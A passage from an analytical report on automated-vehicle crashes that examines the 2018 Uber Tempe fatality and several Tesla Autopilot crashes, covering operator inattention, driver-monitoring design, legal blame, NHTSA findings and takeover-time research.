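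In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for this, and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Its managers wanted operators to "crush miles", and the company boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a solo driver would normally test only more mature software, and that the change made his colleagues uneasy. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

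Vasquez began her training as the second person in the car and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. When two people were in the car, the second person made notes on a laptop. An operator working alone made them on a tablet, which was easier to use but meant looking away from the road she was responsible for watching.

With nobody in the passenger seat, only the camera could show that an operator was not watching. Uber said that managers checked the recordings at random, but it could not document how often. It admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. One supervisor told Wired that the company did not monitor drivers live because it did not want them to feel spied on. No colleague had ever reported Vasquez, but once she worked alone, colleagues had little chance to see what she was doing.

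Between April 2017 and February 2018, these few checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. From these cases, the company could tell that its last safeguard, the operator, sometimes failed. But the count can't be used to estimate the rate of phone use, because Uber mostly checked operators it already suspected and kept records only when it found a violation.

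On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, warned executives and lawyers by email. According to Wired, he wrote that some of the car operators seemed poorly trained, and that in February they had damaged a vehicle almost every other day. He wanted Uber to return to two people per car and to run a much smaller fleet.

Each of these decisions had a reason, and most would have been tolerable if the others had been different. A car with weak emergency braking is less dangerous with Volvo's system running as a backup, and a lone operator is less likely to watch television if someone regularly reviews the video. Uber's self-driving unit had nobody whose main job was to consider the decisions together. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management,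 was also its safety manager. Landsberg said the company had shown "complacency" too, by removing the second person because the tests were going well.

Arizona did not fill the gap, as it required no application to test self-driving cars. Its governor had invited Uber after California revoked the registrations of the company's test cars. A committee set up to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. One member told investigators that the committee had thought many other states' laws held back innovation.

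### Who answered for the death

The first official comments favoured Uber. Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether the car or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The police then released the car's video, in which Herzberg appears out of darkness about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person could see much further than the video showed.

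The police later concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. Green objects that the police used reaction times for ordinary drivers, although people who supervise automation respond more slowly. This is a good reason to doubt the precise figure, but it does little to excuse Vasquez, because her main problem was looking away rather than reacting slowly after seeing a pedestrian.

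Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding a lawsuit, the company also avoided a possible court precedent on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. The Yavapai County Attorney took the criminal case because the local prosecutor had a potential conflict of interest, and in March 2019 decided not to charge the company. In a letter quoted by KQED, the office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

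The NTSB published its findings that November. It named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone was distracting her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the agency traced to a poor safety culture
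- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs (tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood)
- insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department

Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis. The report states that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and then gives a person's failure to monitor as the cause. These statements are compatible, because a failure to monitor can cause a crash and still have predictable causes of its own. But he is right that the wording matters, because a reader who sees only the first sentence of the finding learns that a driver was on her phone, while most of the report is about Uber. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

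In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, which carried four to eight years in prison. No one else faced charges. An Uber programme manager had earlier phoned the detective in charge to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and said the company was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can later reclassify, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) lists it as non-dangerous. Because there was no trial, no jury weighed her account of the two phones or considered how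 far Uber's decisions should reduce her guilt.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2016) described this pattern of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*, two years before the crash. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the people who built it. In the published version, Elish (2019) describes such operators as having only "limited knowledge, capacity, or control".

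John Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* puts Vasquez in this position alongside the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of flight 447. Her case fits well, because several groups of people made decisions that contributed to Herzberg's death but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Employees told Wired they were surprised that no Uber executive lost a job over the death.

Elish's description of the operator fits Vasquez less well. Her knowledge was adequate. She had trained for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and the NTSB ruled out ignorance of the driving system as a factor. She also had control, because touching the brake or turning the wheel would have switched the system off at once. Her capacity is harder to judge. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, but hours of watching a car that rarely needs help make it hard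 to stay attentive.

Vasquez's case also differs from the earlier accidents. The crew at Three Mile Island were trying to protect the reactor, but a light and a gauge misled them. The pilots of flight 447 were frightened and confused, but they were also working on the problem. Nothing misled Vasquez about the road ahead. She had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds but was not looking, because of something she had brought into the car against the rules. So it would be wrong to call her merely a scapegoat.

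The official investigation also faulted Uber. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and Uber. Three dealt with the risk that operators stop paying attention, which the agency treated as a problem for companies and regulators to manage. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation, though its self-driving unit attracted a billion dollars of new investment about a year after the crash.

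Elish's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how the courts divided the blame than as a defence of Vasquez. She was at fault, and a conviction for endangerment seems fair on the evidence. But Uber had already dismissed or retrained 18 people for using phones at the wheel, and it kept sending out cars that could kill a pedestrian if one person was distracted.

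## Tesla Autopilot crashes: inattention and misread controls

Uber had a camera facing its operator but rarely looked at the video. The Teslas in the crashes described here used the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel as a measure of attention.

### What Autopilot did and what it missed

Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows behind a slower vehicle. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, mainly by following the painted lines and the vehicle ahead. A driver can use the cruise control alone, but Autosteer works only when the cruise control is on.

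The NTSB's report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), reproduces the owner's manual warnings about both functions. According to the manual, the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead had just moved out of the way. Autosteer could fail where lane lines were hard to make out or bright light shone into the camera.

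Crossing traffic was another situation the automation handled poorly. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers a crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla hit a truck turning across its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said it had designed the system to brake for crossing vehicles.

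Tesla's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also available whether or not Autopilot was on. But Tesla had designed them mainly to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the car would brake only if the radar and camera data agreed. NHTSA's tests of such systems stopped at 45 mph. A driver who looked away at highway speed therefore could not rely on these systems as a backup.

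### Force on the wheel as a measure of attention

A sensor in the steering system measures torque, the turning force on the wheel. The weight of a resting hand often registers, but a light touch may not. Pressing a button on the wheel or using the turn signal also counts as a response. If the system detects nothing for long enough, a message on the instrument panel tells the driver to hold the wheel. A chime follows 15 seconds later, and a second one 10 seconds after that. If the driver does nothing for another 5 seconds, the car slows to a stop in its lane.

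In early 2018, on a divided highway at more than 45 mph, Autopilot gave its first warning after three minutes without detected torque on the steering wheel if the car was following another vehicle, and after two minutes if it was not. NHTSA had found that most crash events give a driver less than three seconds to notice the danger and react. A warning after two or three minutes can help in such an emergency only by getting drivers into the habit of paying attention. European rules required the first warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there complied.

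Shorter intervals would not fix the more basic problem that the sensor detects hands on the wheel, while driving depends mostly on eyes. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road carefully with a hand resting too lightly to register. In *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), about a crash in Culver City, California, the NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement.

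### Four crashes compared

The fourth crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one at Williston. The details in the table come from the three reports above and from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

| | Williston, May 2016 | Culver City, January 2018 | Mountain View, March 2018 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
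|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Truck turning across the road | Parked fire truck | Concrete barrier between two lanes | Truck crossing from a driveway |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 31 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Time visible | Up to 10.4 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds | About 6 seconds from the car's first turn towards it | About 4 seconds from when the truck began to cross |
| Hands detected | 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot | 78 seconds in 29 minutes | About two-thirds of the Autopilot time, but not in the last 6 seconds | Not in the last 7.7 seconds |
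| Hands-off alerts | Seven messages and six chimes during the trip | Four messages and one chime in the last 14 minutes | Two messages and one chime, none in the last 15 minutes | None |
| Collision warning | None | 0.49 seconds before impact | None | None |
| Driver's action | None | None | None | None |
| Probable cause | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation | Driver's inattention and overreliance; a design that let him disengage; use against Tesla's guidance | Autopilot steering out of its lane; driver's distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention due to overreliance |

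The NTSB also named Autopilot's design or its monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor in the three fatal crashes.

In the Williston crash, the two drivers could have seen each other for 10.4 seconds after the car came over a rise. A witness saw the car come over the rise before the truck started to turn, so the truck was an obstacle for less than 10.4 seconds. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

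The steering-wheel torque sensor detected the Mountain View driver's hands about 66 percent of the time Autopilot was on, compared with about 1 percent for the Williston driver and about 4 percent for the Culver City driver. Yet the Mountain View driver was probably playing a game on his phone. Three drivers are too few to establish a pattern, but his case shows that a driver can do fairly well on this measure and still miss a barrier straight ahead.

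At Delray Beach, the driver had turned Autosteer on less than 10 seconds before the crash, and the system stopped detecting his hands about two seconds later. That is too little time for the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described to set in. He drove that road every day and had owned the car for about three months, so a more likely explanation is that he had come to expect Autopilot to handle the driving. At 69 mph, the first hands-off message would have appeared after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile.

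At Culver City, the cruise control made the problem worse by speeding up. It was set to 80 mph, and the lane appeared empty after the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the fire truck. An attentive driver who sees a vehicle suddenly swerve out of the lane has reason to look ahead and slow down. This driver noticed the lane change but told investigators that he never saw the fire truck, although its emergency lights were flashing. He had coffee and a bagel and may have been adjusting the radio. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device, but the phone records do not show whether he was.

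### Mountain View in detail

The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple who had received his Tesla Model X about four months earlier. His wife said he had become very familiar with Autopilot and watched videos about it in his spare time. On the morning of 23 March 2018 he was driving to work along US Highway 101, as he did several times a week. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes when he reached the junction with State Route 85.

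At this junction the leftmost lane exits to Route 85, while the driver's lane, the next one over, continues along Highway 101. Between them is a *gore*, a triangle of pavement that widens from a point over 630 feet until it reaches a concrete barrier. The triangle had no markings inside it, so its two white edge lines looked rather like the edges of a lane. The line next to the driver's lane had faded.

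About 5.9 seconds before impact and 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, and the car entered the triangular gore at 64 mph. Two seconds later it was in the middle of the gore. The car it had been following had stayed in the proper lane, so the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The Tesla accelerated toward the driver's set speed of 75 mph, going from 62 mph to 71 before it hit the barrier. The Tesla gave no alert, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

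The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane or picked up a stronger line on the left. The low sun may have affected the camera, although investigators who drove the route at the same hour could still see the lines. Tesla had released new vision software nine days earlier, but 13 attempts to send it to this car failed because of a poor connection. Nobody knows whether the new version would have kept the car in the lane.

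In this crash, Autopilot steered the car out of a safe lane and towards the barrier, whereas in the other three it failed to respond to something in the road. The driver knew Autopilot could steer out of a safe lane because he had corrected it near the same junction before, so ignorance of the fault does not explain the crash.

The evidence that he was distracted is circumstantial but fairly strong. A game was the frontmost application on his phone when the car crashed. Over the previous eleven and a half minutes, the phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the NTSB's estimate for online play. The phone's logs also showed the game active on each of the four previous mornings while he drove to work with Autopilot on. His wife said he loved such games but never played them while driving, and the logs cannot show whether the phone was in his hand. But he had a clear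 view of the barrier. Orange cones marked one side of the gore, and a plastic barricade lay in the car's path. His failure to react over more than 500 feet is hard to explain unless he was looking elsewhere.

His death also had a cause unrelated to Autopilot. A crash attenuator, a device that crumples to slow a car gradually, normally protected the end of the barrier. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota had crushed it at more than 75 mph, and the Toyota's driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state's transportation department, whose workers found it eight days after the Toyota crash. They did not repair it until three days after the Tesla crash. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

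### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Four investigations are too few to show how typical these drivers were. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's analysis of 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency studied 446 in detail, using video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, along with videos and logs for some.

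| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
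| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA set aside the last five groups, which covered 489 crashes, and focused on the remaining 467. About half of the original allegations therefore gave it little or no information about how people supervise Autopilot.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, between five and ten seconds in 40, between two and five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in only eight. More than half of these drivers therefore had at least five seconds, longer than the fire truck at Culver City was in view.

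NHTSA could also determine what drivers did before impact in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered that late. One of the cars hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. The agency judged that an attentive driver could have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

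Because this sample includes only crashes, it cannot show how often Autopilot drivers fail to respond. The visibility times also overstate how long drivers had to react. At 65 mph a car covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, and from that distance a driver may see a vehicle without being able to tell that it has stopped. But even a driver who recognised the danger late would usually brake before the last second, so the late or missing reactions are better evidence of inattention than the visibility times are.

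NHTSA also found that these drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's own requirements for driver engagement. This finding supports the NTSB's criticism of the torque sensor and draws on far more cases than the NTSB's four investigations.

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, which followed the Williston crash, in January 2017 because it had found no defect, and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. On that view, the driver was responsible for avoiding a truck that Autopilot could not detect. The later investigation examined whether the design kept drivers attentive enough to do so. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed that investigation in April, found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars over the problem.

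#### Would they have looked away anyway?

Drivers also use their phones in ordinary cars. A national survey cited in the NTSB's Mountain View report estimated that at a typical daylight moment in 2018, 9.7 percent of US drivers were using some type of phone. Some of the drivers in NHTSA's sample would probably have been distracted without Autopilot, but a study of crashes alone cannot show how many.

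The NTSB cites an on-road study by Banks and colleagues, *Is Partially Automated Driving a Bad Idea?* (2018), as evidence that drivers often disengage from driving while the automation is on, sometimes briefly and sometimes for long periods. Automation could plausibly make distractions last longer, too. Someone who looks down while steering by hand soon drifts out of the lane, and the drift or another driver's horn brings their eyes back to the road. Autosteer prevents the drift, so the driver loses that cue to look up.

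### When half of Autopilot is off

Besides crashes where drivers looked away, NHTSA's review included 111 in which the driver seems to have turned Autosteer off by accident while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer steered itself, and it left the road or drifted out of its lane.

The steering wheel made this mistake easy. Drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to satisfy the torque sensor, or the system counted them as inattentive. But turning it a little harder cancelled Autosteer, the function they were supposed to be supervising. The Culver City driver had noticed this, and told the NTSB that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he was holding the wheel.

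When a driver steered with Autosteer on, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering at all.

After Autosteer was cancelled, the driver had to notice that only Autopilot's speed control was still working. On the instrument panel of the 2016 Model S, a steering-wheel icon is blue when Autosteer is active and grey when it is only available. Because the car keeps a steady speed, the driver may think nothing has changed. This mode confusion is much like the confusion over the flight director on flight 447.

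In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override, so drivers had very little time to discover the mistake. NHTSA inferred what drivers believed from logs of what their hands did, and it says only that they "may have" cancelled Autosteer unknowingly. A driver who took over on purpose and then steered badly could leave a similar record. Tesla's recall was partly meant to reduce mode confusion, so the company evidently accepted that the displays or controls could mislead people.

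#### The accelerator at Key Largo

The other half of Autopilot was inactive in a crash at Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

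McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. A driver in this position can feel the car steering itself and assume that it will also stop. If McGee assumed this, he was wrong about the mode. But he was also not looking at the road, which alone would explain why he did not brake. The manual warned that the cruise control might miss stationary vehicles, so the car might not have stopped even if he had lifted his foot.

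According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver of a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A driver who does that is hardly relying on the car to control its speed, so an accelerator override does not always indicate trust in Autopilot.

### The Benavides verdict

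Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, so no civil jury ever divided the blame for her death. In the Key Largo case, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible in August 2025, which left most of the fault with McGee. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that the award against Tesla was about $243 million, including about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

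Tesla appealed the verdict and blamed the driver, who was speeding and had overridden the system with his foot. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a cap in Florida law. The appeal was still pending when Ifeng reported on the brief later that month.

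The jury's split resembles the NTSB's findings in the other fatal crashes, where human inattention was part of the probable cause and Autopilot's design contributed to it. But assigning Tesla a third of the fault is a legal judgment about who should pay, not a finding that a better design would have prevented a third of the crash. The jury did reject the idea that a driver's obvious mistake ends the manufacturer's responsibility. The cap affects only how much Tesla would pay.

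### Tesla's defence

Tesla warned its customers about Autopilot's limitations. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about them. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to acknowledge on the screen that it did not make the car autonomous and agree to pay attention to the road. Each time they switched it on, the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

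The Culver City driver had not read his manual, but he told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered that he had been told to keep his hands on the wheel, and he knew of a specific fault on his own route. Both men knew enough to be careful, and what they knew mattered less than how they behaved after many uneventful trips. Their cases weaken the argument, which NHTSA also makes, that the name Autopilot misled people, but they equally weaken Tesla's reliance on warnings.

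Tesla also left the choice of road to the driver. Its manual said that Autosteer was for limited-access highways, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings. The Delray Beach road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla told the NTSB that design limits on where a system can be used do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This is consistent with the driver's formal responsibility at Level 2, but it makes safety depend on the judgement of a driver whose experience with the system has given them little reason to be cautious.

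#### What the crash rates compare

Tesla also cites its own published figures, in which its cars travel farther between crashes with Autopilot on than without it. If Autopilot prevents more crashes than inattentive supervision causes, it could make driving safer overall even though some drivers supervise it badly. A collection of crashes cannot refute this because it leaves out any crashes that Autopilot prevented.

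But Tesla's manual recommends Autopilot for highways, while people drive by hand on every kind of road, including city streets with junctions and pedestrians. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot has no effect on crashes. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using it will crash about once every 3.6 million miles. If only 30 percent of the other miles are on highways, cars driven by hand will crash about once every 1.3 million miles. Autopilot would look nearly three times as safe only because more of its miles were on highways.

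Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot. They may sensibly switch it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, but those difficult miles then count as manual driving, which makes the comparison even less fair.

The published rates also leave out many crashes. According to NHTSA, they generally count only those that set off an airbag or a similar explosive-powered safety device. Airbags deployed in 18 percent of the crashes reported to US police in 2021. Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a working antenna and a mobile signal, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the company had not learned about from this data.

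Missing crashes would distort the comparison only if a different share were missing from each group, which could happen if Autopilot led to different kinds of crash. At Williston, the airbags did not deploy when the car went under the trailer at 74 mph and lost its roof. They deployed about eight seconds later, when it hit a utility pole. If the car had rolled to a stop in the grass instead, a count based on airbag deployments might have missed this fatal crash.

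A fairer test would compare similar cars on the same roads, in similar weather, with Autopilot on and off. It would need public data on where and how far people drive with the system. After Williston, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report their crashes and the miles driven with such systems on. In 2020 the NTSB classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

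## How much time a supervisor has and how much one needs

The visibility times in the Tesla crash investigations run until impact, but a driver can't use all of those seconds because a car needs time and distance to stop after the driver brakes. To judge whether an attentive person could have prevented a crash, one has to subtract what the car needs to stop and compare the rest with the time people need to react.

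### The inequality

Supervision can work only if

time from first visible sign to harm > looking + understanding + deciding + acting + machine's response

The first four terms on the right add up to the takeover time. The machine's response is the time the equipment needs after the person has acted, such as the time for brakes to slow a car or for pumps to refill a reactor. Subtracting this response from the left-hand side gives the time budget.

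A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, work out what to do, and act, and safety measures usually shorten only one of these steps. Uber told its operators to hold a foot above the brake, which saves a few tenths of a second when they brake but doesn't help an operator who is looking at a phone. A chime helps a driver notice a problem sooner but may leave the driver with more to work out.

For a braking car, the machine's response is easy to calculate. A car moving at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so the stopping distance is

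d = v²/2a

Doubling the speed doubles the distance a car covers while its driver reacts, but it quadruples the distance the car needs to brake.

### Tempe by time and by distance

Police tests at the Tempe crash site showed that Uber's car could slow at an average of 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared). At 44 mph (64.5 feet per second), it needed about 70 feet to stop.

The NTSB started its main calculation 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a curve and was 243 feet from the crash site. It reasoned that drivers in a curve seldom look outside their own lane, so even an attentive operator might have missed Elaine Herzberg earlier. It concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight. The agency seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop, which it gives as 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact.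 (The printed figures give 1.8, presumably because of rounding.)

Calculating from distance gives a longer time. If the car needed 70 of the 243 feet to brake, it could travel the other 173 feet at full speed before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds.

The two results differ because braking delays the car's arrival. The 3.9 seconds are for a car that hardly slowed down. A braking car covers its last 70 feet at half its original speed on average, so it reaches the crash site about a second later than it would without braking. Subtracting the whole braking time ignores this extra second. The NTSB's method in effect requires the car to have stopped by the time the collision actually happened, and a driver who braked at 1.9 seconds would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg.

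The same correction applies when counting from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected her 350 feet away. The NTSB allowed 3.5 seconds from that point, and the distance method gives 4.3. Both methods ignore the time brakes take to reach full force, so the true values are slightly lower than the distance method suggests. The NTSB's figures are still cautious, and the correction strengthens its conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

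### The last 1.2 seconds

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. About 72 to 76 feet of road remained, depending on how one accounts for the car slowing slightly before the upcoming turn.

| Braking from 43.2 mph | Distance needed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| At the software's limit of 0.71 g | About 88 feet | 72 to 76 feet |
| At the 0.92 g the car could achieve | About 68 feet | 72 to 76 feet |

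The software correctly calculated that it could not stop the car in time within its own braking limit. In theory, full braking would have stopped the car with 4 to 8 feet to spare. But the car covered more than 6 feet every tenth of a second, so even a short delay while the brakes built up force would have used up that margin.

A human could not have done better once the car recognised the emergency. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and had barely begun to steer when the car hit Herzberg, so she needed roughly a second to make her first movement. If the car had sounded its alert as soon as it recognised the emergency, an operator with the same reaction time would have had about 0.2 seconds left.

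The car sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was 12 feet from Herzberg and needed about 60 feet to stop. Someone who reacted instantly and braked as hard as the car allowed would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its driving system was disengaging, and Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. With the same reaction time at 44 mph, she would have needed about 264 feet to react and stop. To leave that distance, the car would have had to alert her within 1.3 seconds of first detecting Herzberg. At that stage the software had labelled Herzberg an unknown, stationary object outside the car's path, and the alert was late mainly because the software's prediction was wrong.

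In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the car's factory system, which Uber had switched off, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have left about 1.4 seconds to start braking, enough for someone with a foot over the pedal but not for someone who needed 3 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the system braked by itself 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's walk, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

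In the 17 successful runs, slowing down delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, so it did not have to stop completely. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real success rate might have been lower. Still, when automatic braking follows a warning, an alert driver can act first, but no one's life depends on the driver doing so.

### How long takeovers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself until an alarm sounds, perhaps because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average takeover time was a little under 3 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to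 almost 20.

People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. They took longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task. In conditions where the average takeover time was longer, the times also varied more. A designer can therefore learn little from an average about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

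How long people take to regain control depends partly on how much time they think they have. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading a newspaper. They had no reason to hurry, so the longest times probably don't show how long people need in an emergency.

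Drivers may also drive badly after they take back the controls. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues alerted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, which is much longer than most emergencies last.

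Similarly, all the pilots in Landman's experiment responded to the surprise stall, but most did not begin by lowering the nose. They would still count as having taken over if takeover time were measured to the first movement.

These experiments probably make supervisors look quicker than they are. Participants expect something to happen and know that researchers are watching them, while Vasquez had driven the same route more than 70 times. Most of the experiments also include an alert, which removes most of the delay before a driver looks back at the road. Without an alert, that delay lasts for the rest of the driver's glance away. Vasquez looked down for five seconds before the crash, and her car covered well over 300 feet in that time.

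The stopping formula allows a rough comparison with the Tesla crashes. The table uses speeds and visibility times from the NTSB's investigations and, as an approximation, the Uber car's braking rate for every car.

| Crash | Speed | Hazard visible for | Distance to stop | Time left for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, from the end of the curve | 44 mph | 3.9 seconds | 70 feet | 2.7 seconds |
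| Culver City | 31 mph | 3 to 4 seconds | 35 feet | 2.2 to 3.2 seconds |
| Delray Beach | 69 mph | About 4 seconds | 173 feet | About 2.3 seconds |
| Mountain View | 64 mph | 5.9 seconds | 149 feet | 4.4 seconds |
| Williston | 74 mph | Up to 10.4 seconds | 199 feet | Up to 8.6 seconds |

At Culver City and Delray Beach, a driver with an average takeover time might not have stopped completely, though even late braking would have made the crash less severe. At Mountain View and Williston, the same driver would have had time to spare. None of the four Tesla drivers braked or steered, so slow reactions do not explain these crashes. Having only a short time to respond matters because it leaves a driver almost no time to look away.

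### When the car cannot tell that it cannot see

A system can alert its supervisor early enough only if it detects that something is wrong. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, and it detects the road with cameras alone. According to KQED, nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles also use radar and laser sensors, which help in the dark or in poor visibility.

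Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, then added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

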